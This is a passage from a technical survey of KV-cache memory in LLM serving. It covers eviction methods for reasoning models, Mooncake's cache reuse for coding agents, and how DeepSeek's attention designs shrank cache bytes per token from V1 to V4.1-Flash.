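The main danger is that later queries may depend on a token that recent queries did not attend to. Kim and colleagues traced this in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as it worked on a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one head, most queries between tokens 1,066 and 1,092 attended to the preceding 200 tokens or so, but those at tokens 1,068 and 1,090 attended to tokens 100 to 450, which contained the model's plan and the problem's constraints. If none of the recent queries attends that far back when the software calculates its scores, the software may delete the plan.

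BeaconKV therefore keeps up to 32 older queries that differ strongly from one another and uses them in the scoring alongside recent ones. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B with a budget of 2,048 tokens scored 51.3% using 32 recent queries and 64.6% using 16 recent and 16 older ones.

### What a fixed budget gains

*ReasonAlloc* reports throughput for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory. With the full cache, the GPU could handle four requests at once at 8K output tokens each but only two at 16K, and throughput fell from 70.45 to 39.66 tokens per second. With the cache limited to 1,024 tokens, it handled eight requests at either length and produced 218.82 tokens per second at 16K.

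Most of this 5.5-fold gain comes from running four times as many requests at once, since each request ran only about 1.4 times as fast. R-KV and SnapKV, another eviction method, reached almost the same throughput with the same budget, so dividing the budget unevenly had little effect on speed.

The gains were larger on a bigger system. Wang, Li and colleagues ran the same model on three GPUs with 288 GB of memory in total (*Crystal-KV*, 2026), whereas Kim and colleagues used a single 80 GB A100.

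| Test | Output tokens per request | Full cache | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReasonAlloc*, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16K | 2 requests, 40 tokens/s | 1,024 tokens: 8 requests, 219 tokens/s |
| *Crystal-KV*, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18,700 | 25 requests, 175 tokens/s | 1,024 tokens: 379 requests, 2,141 tokens/s |
| *BeaconKV*, Qwen3-4B | 32K | 14 requests, 82 tokens/s | 2K tokens: 192 requests, 705 tokens/s |

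These full-cache speeds are low for the hardware. In the A100 test, an average step should read about 42 GB, which takes roughly 21 milliseconds at the chip's rated bandwidth and would give around 670 tokens per second, eight times the measured speed. In the *Crystal-KV* test, the 25 full caches need 61 GB by the size formula, far less than the memory available. Production software would use the hardware better in both cases, so the ratios in the table may not hold for a commercial service.

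Eviction can slow a model down when outputs are short. On school-level mathematics questions, *Hold Onto That Thought* reports 30.7 tokens per second with the full cache and between 23 and 30 with the five eviction methods. A short cache takes little time to read, but the software still has to score its entries.

Cheng, Guo and colleagues found in *Gossamer* (2026) that one scoring pass over 512 entries can take up to 12 times as long as computing attention over them, which is why most methods do it only once every hundred tokens or so. They designed a chip that calculates the scores during attention, when its processors would otherwise be waiting for memory. The chip deletes each low-priority token, merges it with a similar one or stores it in fewer bits. Nobody has built the chip, but in simulations with outputs of 8,192 tokens, its throughput was up to 16.7 times that of a full cache and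 1.8 times that of R-KV.

### Which tasks lose accuracy

The next table gives the percent accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *ReasonAlloc*. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and the AIME problems are harder. The model could write up to 16,384 tokens on MATH-500 and 32,768 on AIME.

| Budget in tokens | MATH-500, R-KV | MATH-500, ReasonAlloc | AIME 2024, R-KV | AIME 2024, ReasonAlloc |
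|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 51.8 | 61.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 256 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 10.4 | 20.0 |
| 512 | 76.5 | 82.5 | 28.3 | 32.1 |
| 1,024 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 |
| 2,048 | 82.8 | 89.4 | 49.2 | 50.4 |
| Full cache | 89.2 | 89.2 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

With a budget of 1,024 tokens, which gave the 5.5-fold speedup, ReasonAlloc loses three points on MATH-500 and about one on AIME. Smaller budgets reduce scores much more on the harder problems. With 256 tokens, the model keeps four fifths of its score on MATH-500 but only two fifths on AIME. *Gossamer* shows the same pattern. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, even with eight attempts at each problem.

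*BeaconKV* gives similar results for this model at 1,024 tokens, with 86.7% on MATH-500 and 45.0% on AIME. But the same budget doesn't preserve accuracy for every model. Qwen3-4B scored 64.6% on AIME with 2,048 tokens and 33.3% with 1,024. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 54.4% with the full cache to 51.1% with a 2K budget and 42.2% with 1K. Choosing the smaller budget would nearly double throughput, from 705 to 1,346 tokens per second, but lower the LiveCodeBench score by about nine more points.

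*Crystal-KV* reports a more favorable result for code. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning tokens the model attends to when writing its final answer receive attention on and off until the end of the reasoning, while most others receive it only briefly. Their method scores each token, raising the score whenever the token gets substantial attention and lowering it in between. On easier problems from the programming site Codeforces, accuracy with a tenth of the cache reached 105% of the full-cache level. Wang and colleagues suggest that deleting misleading intermediate steps helped the model. The method needed a larger cache for mathematics, where they found the important information more widely scattered.

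*Hold Onto That Thought* covers a wider range of tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from R1-Distill-Llama-8B with H2O, a method that keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention overall.

| Task | Full cache | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46 | 20 | 36 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70 | 37 | 61 |
| ReClor (reading and logic) | 51 | 3 | 38 |
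| FOLIO (formal logic) | 47 | 7 | 46 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step general knowledge) | 74 | 25 | 79 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75 | 48 | 73 |

With 512 tokens, the model recovers almost fully on everyday knowledge and formal logic, but not on mathematics or on logic questions about a passage of text. Each figure is based on about 200 answers, so the apparent gain on StrategyQA could be due to chance.

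These tests disagree with the others about R-KV, so an operator can't safely choose a method from a single published comparison. On MATH-500 with 512 tokens, R-KV scored 2% in *Hold Onto That Thought* and 76.5% in *ReasonAlloc*. Part of the gap comes from *Hold Onto That Thought*'s limit of 2,048 output tokens, which cut off many answers and held even the full cache to 46%. The limit can't explain the fall from 46% to 2%, so the two versions of R-KV probably differ in their software or settings. *Hold Onto That Thought* also ranks a modified SnapKV far ahead of R-KV, whereas *ReasonAlloc*, *Crystal-KV* and *Gossamer* all rank R-KV above SnapKV in mathematics.

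### Whether eviction lengthens the reasoning

A model that loses part of its work may repeat it. ReasonAlloc's tests include an AIME problem about counting the triples of whole numbers that satisfy two equations. With R-KV, the model derived a useful relation between the unknowns, lost track of it, then tried one value after another and answered 7 instead of 601. With ReasonAlloc's division of the budget, the model kept the relation and solved the problem. This is one example, but it shows how eviction can replace a short derivation with a long search.

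In *Hold Onto That Thought*, most cache eviction methods had a modest effect on average output length. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 1,727 tokens with the full cache, 1,764 with H2O and 1,790 with SnapKV. The average rose to 2,001 with KNorm, which chooses which tokens to keep by the size of their keys. In one case with KNorm, the model repeatedly redefined the same quantities and never reached an answer. StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, shortened the average slightly to 1,655. Outputs were capped at 2,048 tokens, so the averages don't show how long the longest ones would have been. Eviction had no similar effect on the output length of Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model.

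Eviction is less beneficial if it makes the model's reasoning longer, but the throughput tests don't measure this effect because they fix the number of tokens generated per request. If eviction made ReasonAlloc's outputs 20% longer, its 5.5-fold gain in tokens per second would become a 4.6-fold gain in answers per second. The gain would fall further if users had to repeat requests because of wrong answers.

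### What happens to reasoning tokens after the answer

Once the model has answered, the server can often discard the reasoning. DeepSeek's chat format for R1 removes the reasoning from earlier turns before the model processes the user's next message. If R1-Distill-Llama-8B receives a 200-token question, reasons for 16,000 tokens and writes a 500-token answer, the full cache takes 2.2 GB, but the question and answer alone need 92 MB.

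The server can't delete only the reasoning from the cache, because the answer's keys and values depend on it. It can keep the question's cache, but it has to run the answer through prefill again without the reasoning. This takes little time for a 500-token answer, so in ordinary chat the memory used for reasoning is mostly temporary.

Keeping earlier reasoning is more useful for agents, which alternate between reasoning and using tools, such as searching files or running code, and may still need a plan they made earlier. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model, keeps its reasoning through a series of tool calls and drops it only when the user sends a new message. An agent might take 50 steps, each with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 1,000 tokens of commands and results. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, its cache would reach 13.1 GB if it kept everything and 6.6 GB if it dropped the reasoning after each step.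 The server may also have to hold that cache while the agent waits for a tool to finish, even though the accelerator is generating no tokens for it.

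## Mooncake: reusing and moving the caches of long conversations

Each time a tool returns output, an agent sends its whole history back to the model with a few hundred new tokens at the end. If the server deleted the cache after the last reply, it has to run the whole history through prefill again. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot, built a serving system called Mooncake to avoid this. Mooncake keeps finished caches in the DRAM and flash drives of its GPU servers and sends them over the network to the machines that need them.

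*Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs on thousands of servers and processes more than 100 billion tokens a day. According to Moonshot's records, the system let Kimi handle 115% more requests on Nvidia A800 GPUs, and 107% more on H800s, than the company's earlier system. PyTorch (2026) added Mooncake to its ecosystem in February 2026, and the software now works with the serving programs vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM.

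### One request from a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent uses Llama 3 70B and has a history of 32,000 tokens. It runs a test, which prints 430 tokens of output, and sends all 32,430 tokens to the server. Mooncake handles the request like this:

1. The scheduler divides the text into blocks, here of 256 tokens, and looks for each block among the stored caches. The first 125 blocks match, which covers the whole history.
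2. For every prefill machine, the scheduler estimates how long it would take to fetch the stored blocks, wait in the queue and process the new text. It picks the fastest one, and also a decode machine. If they can't meet the service's time limits, it rejects the request.
3. The prefill machine loads the history's 10.5 GB of cache from DRAM into its GPUs' HBM.
4. It runs only the 430 new tokens through the model. They attend to the history through the loaded keys and values, and add 0.14 GB to the cache. The machine saves this addition in DRAM.
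5. While prefill is still running, the machine sends the cache to the decode machine one layer at a time.
6. The decode machine copies the complete cache into its HBM, adds the request to its batch and generates a reply, perhaps a 200-token command.
7. The agent runs the command and sends a new request, which starts with the same 32,430 tokens, followed by the command and its output.

The last step goes faster if the decode machine has also saved the cache of its reply. Some services don't seem to do this. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (*TraceLab*, 2026) analyzed logs from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and found that GPT-5.4 mostly reused the cache of its previous output, while GPT-5.5 and the Claude models mostly processed that output again as new input. They suspect that the decode machines in these services can read from the shared store but don't write to it. That makes the system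 simpler, and prefill for a few hundred tokens takes little compute.

### Blocks and matching

Mooncake's blocks come from paged allocation, which the 2023 PagedAttention paper introduced. The software keeps a table for each request that lists its blocks in order, so the blocks can be anywhere in memory. With 16-token blocks, a request wastes space for at most 15 tokens, or 4.9 MB on Llama 3 70B.

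Several tables can point to the same block, so requests that begin with the same text can share one copy of its cache. Before a request writes to a shared block, the software makes a separate copy for that request.

Mooncake finds matches by giving each block a key calculated from its own tokens and all the tokens before them, so two blocks have the same key only if the text up to the end of each block is identical. Block sizes range from 16 to 512 tokens. Smaller blocks allow more of a partial match to be reused, but larger blocks transfer more efficiently over the network.

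When the store is full, Mooncake deletes the block that has gone unused for longest. The server can recompute a deleted block, which takes time but does not reduce accuracy. By contrast, the eviction methods tested on R1's distilled versions make the model continue without the deleted entries. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) compared fourteen more elaborate rules for choosing which block to delete, using records from two public services. Most did little better than deleting the least recently used block, and some did worse.

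### What breaks a match

A match ends at the first token that differs, so the earlier a change comes, the less of the cache the server can reuse. PrivateGPT, an open-source program for asking questions about private documents, used to start its instructions with the current time, down to fractions of a second. Because the time was different in every request, the server couldn't reuse anything after it. The developers fixed this by giving the model only the date.

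The PrivateGPT case comes from *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which also examines 120 caching defects that developers fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 50 of them, the agent changed text that should have stayed the same, for example by inserting a timestamp, reordering its instructions or editing earlier messages. Another 47 came from mismatches with a provider's caching rules. One agent turned caching on only for models with certain names, so caching stopped working when a provider renamed a model. In 108 of the 120 cases, nothing visibly failed, and the agent still gave correct answers, but they took longer and cost more.

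Tool descriptions usually come before the conversation, so, as *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) explains, any change to the set of tools also invalidates the cached prefix. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes two remedies: sorting the tools by name, so that their order never changes, and adding new ones at the end of the list.

Shortening the history also breaks the match. If an agent deletes 1,000 tokens near the start of a 100,000-token history, the cache shrinks by 1%, but the server has to recompute nearly all the rest. Many agents therefore leave the history alone until it nearly fills the context window, then replace it with a summary. Agents did this at least once in 9.7% of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied.

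### Hit rates in chats and coding agents

The hit rate is the share of input tokens for which the server finds a stored cache. Qin and colleagues published two one-hour samples of Kimi's traffic. In these samples, 40% of the input tokens in conversations repeated an earlier prefix, as did 59% of those in tool and agent requests.

Coding agents repeat far more of their input. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, presents records collected from coding tasks that averaged 157 rounds. Each round added only 429 tokens to a context that averaged 32,700. The vLLM project reports similar figures for 610 Codex runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The data from Zhu and colleagues cover about 357,000 model calls from the everyday work of 43 developers.

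| Source | Workload | Input tokens per request | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi conversations | 12,035 (mean) | 40% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi tools and agents | 8,596 (mean) | 59% |
| Wu and colleagues | coding tasks | 32,700 (mean) | 98.7% |
| vLLM | Codex on SWE-bench Pro | 12,000 rising to 80,000 (medians) | 94.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | about 120,000 (median) | 95.7% |

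The Kimi figures assume unlimited storage, and the 98.7% is calculated from the lengths of the texts. The two commercial services actually achieved the 95.7% rate.

Agents depend on these cache hits because they resend their history at every step. A typical run in vLLM's data has 33 turns and grows from 12,000 to 80,000 tokens, so the agent sends about 1.5 million tokens in total. At a hit rate of 94.2%, the server runs about 88,000 of them through prefill, and without reuse it would process 17 times as many. A drop in the hit rate from 98% to 94% triples the prefill work, because the share of tokens that miss the cache rises from 2% to 6%.

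Some agents benefit less. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 workloads and found possible hit rates between 20% and 99%. The lowest was for Open Deep Research, a research agent that divides each task among about 33 separate contexts. Most of these contexts last only one or two model calls, so they have little history to reuse.

Actual hit rates also depend on storage capacity. In Mooncake's tests using a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, a terabyte of DRAM in one server held the caches of 3 million tokens, which gave less than half of the possible hits in most workloads. Getting nearly all of them required room for 50 million tokens, or the DRAM of about 20 servers. Ten prefill machines that shared their caches had hit rates 1.4 to 2.4 times as high as ten that each used only its own, and they spent 24% to 48% less GPU time on prefill.

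DeepSeek's recent models use 890 bytes per token, so those 50 million tokens would take up only 45 GB. But contexts have also grown, and 50 million tokens would cover only about 420 coding sessions of the median length in Zhu and colleagues' data.

Qin and colleagues also compared whole systems, using 16 servers with eight A800s each. They counted the requests that received a first token within 30 seconds and later tokens within a set interval. With a limit of 200 milliseconds between tokens, Mooncake handled 157% more conversation requests than vLLM and 42% more tool and agent requests. The gain for conversations ranged from 59% with a limit of 300 milliseconds to 498% at 100 milliseconds. These results are out of date as a comparison between products. The tests used a 2024 version of vLLM, and Qin and colleagues had to test its prefix reuse and its method for splitting up long prefills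 separately. Current versions can use Mooncake's store.

### When loading beats recomputing

Loading a stored cache takes its size divided by the bandwidth of the connection. Recomputing it takes the number of operations in prefill divided by the speed of the processors. In Llama 3 70B, each token needs 140 billion operations for the weights, plus 2.6 million for every token before it. On average, a token in a prefix of *p* tokens has *p*/2 others before it, which gives

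**operations = *p* × (140 billion + 1.3 million × *p*)**

For 128,000 tokens, that is about 39,000 trillion operations. Eight H100s working at half their peak rate perform about 4,000 trillion operations per second, so they need roughly 10 seconds. Sending the 42 GB cache over a 400-gigabit link, which carries 50 GB per second, takes 0.84 seconds. Loading the cache is therefore about 12 times as fast as recomputing it, and the GPUs can work on other requests in the meantime. At 890 bytes per token, the cache would be 0.11 GB and the transfer would take about 2 milliseconds.

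Loading is faster whenever the bandwidth exceeds a break-even value:

**break-even bandwidth = cache size ÷ prefill time**

In this example, loading the cache is faster than recomputing it only above 4.2 GB per second. For a prefix of 8,000 tokens, the threshold rises to 8.6 GB per second, because shorter texts need less attention work per token and so take less time per token to recompute. Faster processors also raise it. Qin and colleagues calculate a threshold of 6 GB per second for eight A800s and 19 GB per second for eight H800s, with a prefix of about 8,000 tokens and the processors at full speed. A single flash card that reads 4 GB per second would be no faster than recomputing even at 128,000 tokens, so a flash store has to read from many drives at once.

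Measurements support the calculation. When Mooncake had 95% of a 128,000-token prompt in its store, prefill took 92% less time and the first token arrived 86% sooner. Its transfer software moved 40 GB at 87 GB per second over four 200-gigabit links. In tests with slower networks, waiting times rose sharply once total bandwidth fell below 100 gigabits per second.

### Why prefill and decode run on separate machines

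If one server handles both phases, a long prefill, such as the 10-second one in the example, stops output for every other user on those GPUs. The server can shorten these pauses by splitting the prompt into chunks and running decode steps in between. Qin and colleagues found it hard to keep the GPUs busy this way while still delivering tokens on time, so they kept the phases separate. Separation also lets an operator use different chips for each phase. *ARK* (2026) calls it common practice.

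Separating prefill from decode adds network traffic, because every cache has to travel from the prefill machine to the decode machine. A prefill server produces cache at a rate equal to the cache size divided by the prefill time, the same ratio as the break-even bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens, this is about 34 gigabits per second, and the network must sustain this rate to keep the processors busy.

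*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports this rate for six newer models on servers with eight H200 GPUs. Four of the models are hybrids, in which most layers store a fixed amount of data regardless of the text's length.

| Model | Type | Cache produced with 32K-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | grouped-query in every layer | 59.9 Gb/s |
| Qwen3-235B | grouped-query in every layer | 33.4 Gb/s |
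| Qwen3.5-397B | hybrid | 8.3 Gb/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | hybrid | 4.7 Gb/s |
| Kimi Linear | hybrid | 3.9 Gb/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | hybrid | 2.6 Gb/s |

With 512 GPUs doing prefill, MiniMax-M2.5 would need 3,800 gigabits per second of outgoing bandwidth. Ring-2.5-1T would need about 170, which is low enough for a connection between data centers. The paper proposes sending long prompts to a distant site with fast processors and returning the caches over ordinary Ethernet. For a hybrid model with a trillion parameters, it calculates 54% higher throughput than with a single site of 96 cheaper GPUs, or about 15% higher at equal cost. Both gains come from a model of the system based on measured prefill and decode speeds.

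Even inside one data center, transfers can collide when several take the same route. *ARK* plans routes that avoid collisions, using each transfer's size and destination, which are available as soon as prefill ends.

Agents add to the load on the network because the prefill machine first has to fetch the cached history. For the coding agent with 32,000 stored tokens, loading the 10.5 GB cache over a 400-gigabit link takes 0.21 seconds. Eight H100s at half their peak rate could then process the 430 new tokens in about 0.024 seconds. Recomputing everything would take 1.5 seconds, so loading is still faster, but it leaves the GPUs idle most of the time.

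In practice, Wu and colleagues saw their prefill machines use all of their storage bandwidth while the storage connections of the decode machines were nearly idle. Their solution, DualPath, loads part of the history through the decode machines and forwards it over the faster network between GPUs. This increased the throughput of online services to 1.96 times its previous level on average. More bandwidth would also help, but they calculate that data transfer speed fell 14-fold relative to computing speed between Nvidia's Ampere and Blackwell generations.

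### How long to keep an idle cache

A stored cache is useful only if a later request needs it. In Zhu and colleagues' data, half of all tool calls finished within 0.3 seconds. People took longer to reply, with a median pause of 1.4 minutes, and one pause in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. The cache hit rate was 97.5% after a tool result and 84.4% after a message from the user. Misses began after pauses of five minutes, and after an hour nearly every request missed.

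Zhu and colleagues used these pauses to calculate the effect of different storage times. They assumed that all of a request's history would still be stored if the request arrived within the storage time, and none of it if the request arrived later.

| Storage time | Hit rate | Idle cache per GB of active cache | Tokens prefilled per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 GB | 18.9 |
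| 5 minutes | about 94% | about 1.9 GB | 7.4 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 GB | 1.8 |

Keeping idle caches for an hour instead of five minutes requires 2.7 times as much storage for them. This raises the hit rate by less than five points but removes three quarters of the prefill work.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on prices, which Zhu and colleagues leave out of this calculation. An operator breaks even when

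**storage time in hours = chance of reuse × cost of recomputing ÷ cost of storing the cache for one hour**

Recomputing the 42 GB cache takes eight GPUs 10 seconds, or about 4.4 cents if a GPU costs $2 an hour. At nine cents per gigabyte, the price of consumer flash drives in 2026, enough flash for the cache costs $3.80. Spread over a three-year drive life, that is about 0.014 cents an hour. If the user is certain to return, the operator can keep the cache for about 13 days before storage costs more than recomputing. With a 10% chance of return, the limit is 31 hours. In memory that costs 100 times as much per gigabyte, the two limits fall to three hours and 19 minutes. The GPU price and drive life are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out servers, networks and the wear from writing to flash. Still, keeping caches for minutes or hours in DRAM and for days in flash seems reasonable.

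The chance of reuse is harder to estimate, because it differs between applications and the server usually can't distinguish a paused conversation from a finished one. Chen and colleagues found that in one chat service using Alibaba's Qwen models, deleting caches after a fixed five minutes lost 27% of the hits within conversations, yet 51% of the stored data, weighted by time, belonged to conversations that had already ended. They propose that applications signal the end of a session, so the server can keep paused histories and delete finished ones. An agent can easily send this signal, but a chat service often can't determine whether the user will return.

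Shared text needs a different rule, because it stays useful after a session ends. Chen and colleagues suggest counting how many sessions use each block, then moving the rarely used ones to slower storage or deleting them. Deleting blocks used by at most five sessions would lose only 4% of the cache hits between sessions in one business service, but 63% in a document-search workload.

### Less computation, more memory

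Qin and colleagues describe their approach as trading more storage for less computation. The extra storage is the main objection to treating reuse as a way to relieve memory shortages. By Zhu and colleagues' figures, a service that keeps caches for an hour holds about six times as much cache data in total as one that deletes them after each reply. Chen and colleagues estimate that paused sessions account for 73% of the cache that belongs to individual sessions when 100 coding sessions are open at once, and 96% in a chat workload.

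Mooncake could start with underused DRAM already in its GPU servers, but agents soon need more memory than that. Wu and colleagues write that stores based on DRAM and HBM can hold only a small proportion of long agent histories, so they keep the histories on flash drives.

Reusing caches can lower demand for HBM indirectly, because a service that does less prefill needs fewer GPUs for it. In Mooncake's tests, sharing caches between machines saved a quarter to a half of the GPU time for prefill. An operator with steady traffic could buy fewer accelerators and more DRAM or flash. But if the operator uses the spare GPUs to serve more users or longer contexts, total memory demand rises.

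Reusing caches helps decode much less, because an active request still needs its whole cache in HBM, whether the server computed it or loaded it. Storing a shared opening once saves some space, but most of an agent's history is unique to its session. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, Chen and colleagues found that 17.6 GiB of shared cache was enough for 90% of the cache hits between sessions, but the private histories of six concurrent sessions took up more than that.

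## DeepSeek's models from 2023 to 2026: smaller caches and longer contexts

Unlike cache reuse, storing fewer bytes per token also saves HBM during decode, but designers have to build the smaller cache into a model before training. DeepSeek has changed its attention design four times since its first general-purpose language model and has published each version, so its models show how far cache size per token can fall.

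| Model | Release | Attention design | Format of cached numbers | Bytes per token | Context window | Cache at full window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (67B) | November 2023 | grouped-query | 16-bit | 389,120† | 4,096 | 1.6 GB |
| V2 | May 2024 | latent | 16-bit | 69,120 | 131,072 | 9.1 GB |
| V3 | December 2024 | latent | 16-bit | 70,272 | 131,072 | 9.2 GB |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | latent and sparse | 16-bit | 85,888† | 131,072 | 11.3 GB |
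| V3.2 | December 2025 | latent and sparse | mostly 8-bit | about 50,000† | 131,072 | 6.6 GB |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | pooled and sparse | mostly 8-bit | about 5,000† | 1,048,576 | 5.2 GB |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | pooled and sparse | mostly 8-bit | about 3,500† | 1,048,576 | 3.7 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | pooled, sparse and shared across layers | 4-bit | 890 | 1,048,576 | 0.93 GB |

Daggers mark figures calculated from published dimensions or ratios. The last column multiplies bytes per token by the context window.

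The cache for a full context window grew from V1 to V2 and later shrank. V2 cut the bytes stored per token by a factor of 5.6, but its window was 32 times as long, so a full window took 9.1 GB instead of 1.6 GB. V4 lengthened the window from 128K to one million tokens, yet its full window takes less memory than V3's. Several community observers called the longer window the release's main achievement, according to the news site 4o4 AI. V4.1-Flash holds 256 times as many tokens as V1 in about 40% less memory.

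### Checking the 437-fold reduction

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on the newest model, gives a 437-fold reduction in cache bytes per token since V1. V1 included two models, and the figure matches the 67-billion-parameter one. That model has 95 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so it needs 2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes per token, about 437 times the newest model's 890. The 7-billion-parameter model uses multi-head attention with 30 layers and 32 heads and needs 491,520 bytes per token, which would make the reduction 552-fold.

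Most of the reduction comes from storing fewer numbers. V1 stores 194,560 numbers per token and V4.1-Flash stores 1,600, a 122-fold difference. Each number also takes 3.6 times less space, at 4 bits plus some shared scaling factors in V4.1-Flash compared with an assumed 16 bits in V1.

V1's cache was already small for the model's size because its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. With a separate set for each head, it would have needed 3.1 million bytes per token.

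### Latent attention in V2 and V3

The compressed vector that V2 and V3 store for each token and layer has 512 numbers. Every head has two matrices that could expand it into a key and a value of its own. During decode, the software can avoid the expansion. If *q* is a head's query, *c* a compressed vector and *W* the matrix that turns *c* into a key, then

***q* · (*Wc*) = (*W*ᵀ*q*) · *c***

The layer therefore transforms the query once and compares the result directly with the compressed vectors of all earlier tokens. For values, it likewise takes the attention-weighted sum of the compressed vectors and then expands that sum.

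These models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on that position. Without separate treatment, the rotation would come between *q* and *W* and differ for every pair of tokens, so the software could no longer fold *W* into the query. DeepSeek therefore stores 64 extra numbers that carry the position, which brings the total to 576 per token and layer.

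Latent attention also gives the processors more work for each byte they read. All 128 heads in V3 use the same 576 cached numbers for each token, so a layer performs about 240 operations per cached byte, compared with 8 in Llama 3 70B. That is close to the 281 operations per byte needed to keep a B200's processors busy.

DeepSeek's V2 paper reports a cache 93.3% smaller than V1's. That figure includes the effect of compressing V2's cache to about 6 bits per number. With 16-bit numbers in both models, the reduction is 82%. V3 has nearly three times as many parameters as V2 but only one more layer, so its cache per token is less than 2% larger.

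### V3.2 reads less but stores more

V3.2 keeps V3's latent cache and adds an indexer, a small component that chooses which earlier tokens each new token will attend to. For every token, each layer stores an additional index key of 128 numbers. When a new token arrives, the layer does the following:

1. It computes several short index queries and a weight for each.
2. It compares these queries with the index keys of all earlier tokens, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest using the weights. This gives each earlier token one score.
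3. It selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
4. It runs latent attention over those tokens only.

The full latent cache has to stay in memory because the next token may need a different selection of entries. Storing the index keys as well raises the total from 1,152 to 1,408 bytes per token per layer at 16-bit precision, an increase of 22%. A model built like V3.2 would need 83.9 GiB of cache for one million tokens, according to vLLM's calculation.

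At 131,072 tokens, V3.2 cuts the bytes a layer reads only about fourfold, even though the layer attends to just one token in 64, because it still has to read every index key. With 16-bit numbers, the layer reads 34 MB of index keys and 2.4 MB of latent cache, compared with 151 MB if it attended to every token.

### V4 pools several tokens into one entry

V4 shortens the cache by merging neighboring tokens. The report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the model. Compressed sparse attention stores one entry for every 4 tokens and uses an indexer to select which entries to attend to. Heavily compressed attention stores one entry for every 128 tokens and attends to every entry.

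To make an entry, the layer computes a vector of 512 numbers and a set of scores for each token. It turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the vectors. In the layers that write an entry every 4 tokens, each average covers 8 tokens, so text at the boundary between two entries contributes to both. Each entry serves as both key and value, and all query heads share it.

For one million tokens, a layer of the first kind holds 262,144 entries and selects 512 of them in V4-Flash or 1,024 in V4-Pro. A heavily compressed layer holds 8,192 entries, few enough to read in full.

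A token can't attend to the pooled entry for its own group, because that entry would include information from later tokens. With groups of 128, a model using only pooled entries couldn't access the most recent text. So every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, in a sliding window whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

Each cache entry holds 448 numbers at 8 bits each and 64 position-carrying numbers at 16 bits each, or 576 bytes. In layers with an indexer, an index key stored at 4 bits per number adds 64 bytes. Each entry covers a group of tokens, so the cache takes 160 bytes per token in a layer with groups of 4 and 4.5 bytes in a layer with groups of 128. V4-Pro has 30 layers with groups of 4 and 31 with groups of 128, so it needs about 4,900 bytes per token, or 5,000 with scaling factors. The smaller V4-Flash has 43 layers and needs about 3,500.

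*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and V4-Flash needs 7%. Both percentages imply about 50,000 bytes per token for V3.2, which fits a cache stored mostly in 8 bits. With 16-bit numbers in both models, vLLM calculates 9.62 GiB for V4-Pro, 8.7 times less than for V3.2, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the new design rather than the number format.

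### V4.1-Flash shares one cache among many layers

Nearly every layer in V4 writes its own long-range cache entries, but only four of the 40 layers in V4.1-Flash do. The model's first two layers attend only to the sliding window, and each of the other 34 reads entries that one of the four wrote.

Counting from zero, layers 2, 8 and 14 each write one entry for every two tokens. The five layers after each of them reuse its entries and its selection of 512 entries to attend to. Layer 20 writes one entry for every token, and all later layers use those entries. Every fourth layer in this half makes a new selection, so different layers can attend to different parts of the text without storing it again. All layers still compute their own queries and keep their own sliding windows.

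V4.1-Flash therefore stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 4-bit numbers (256 bytes) and 32 bytes of scaling factors. Its index key takes 68 bytes, including scaling factors, which brings the entry to 356 bytes. The total is 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token, which equals the published figure.

V4.1-Flash pools fewer tokens into each cache entry than V4 did, so it stores long-range context in finer detail. Sharing entries across layers saves enough memory to make this possible. If each of the model's 38 long-range layers wrote its own entries at the same rates, it would need more than 10,000 bytes per token, about three times as many as V4-Flash.

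The 4-bit format nearly halves the size of an entry. DeepSeek applied the rounding during the last stage of training so the model could adapt to the lost precision. Methods such as TurboQuant instead compress the cache of a finished model. DeepSeek kept the sliding windows in 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding.

The other major change, the causal encoder-decoder design, mainly saves computation. In an ordinary model, a layer's keys and values depend on the output of the layer below, so every prompt token has to pass through all the layers. In V4.1-Flash, layer 20 computes the long-range entries for the second half of the model from the output of the first half, so only the last 128 prompt tokens go through the remaining layers. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

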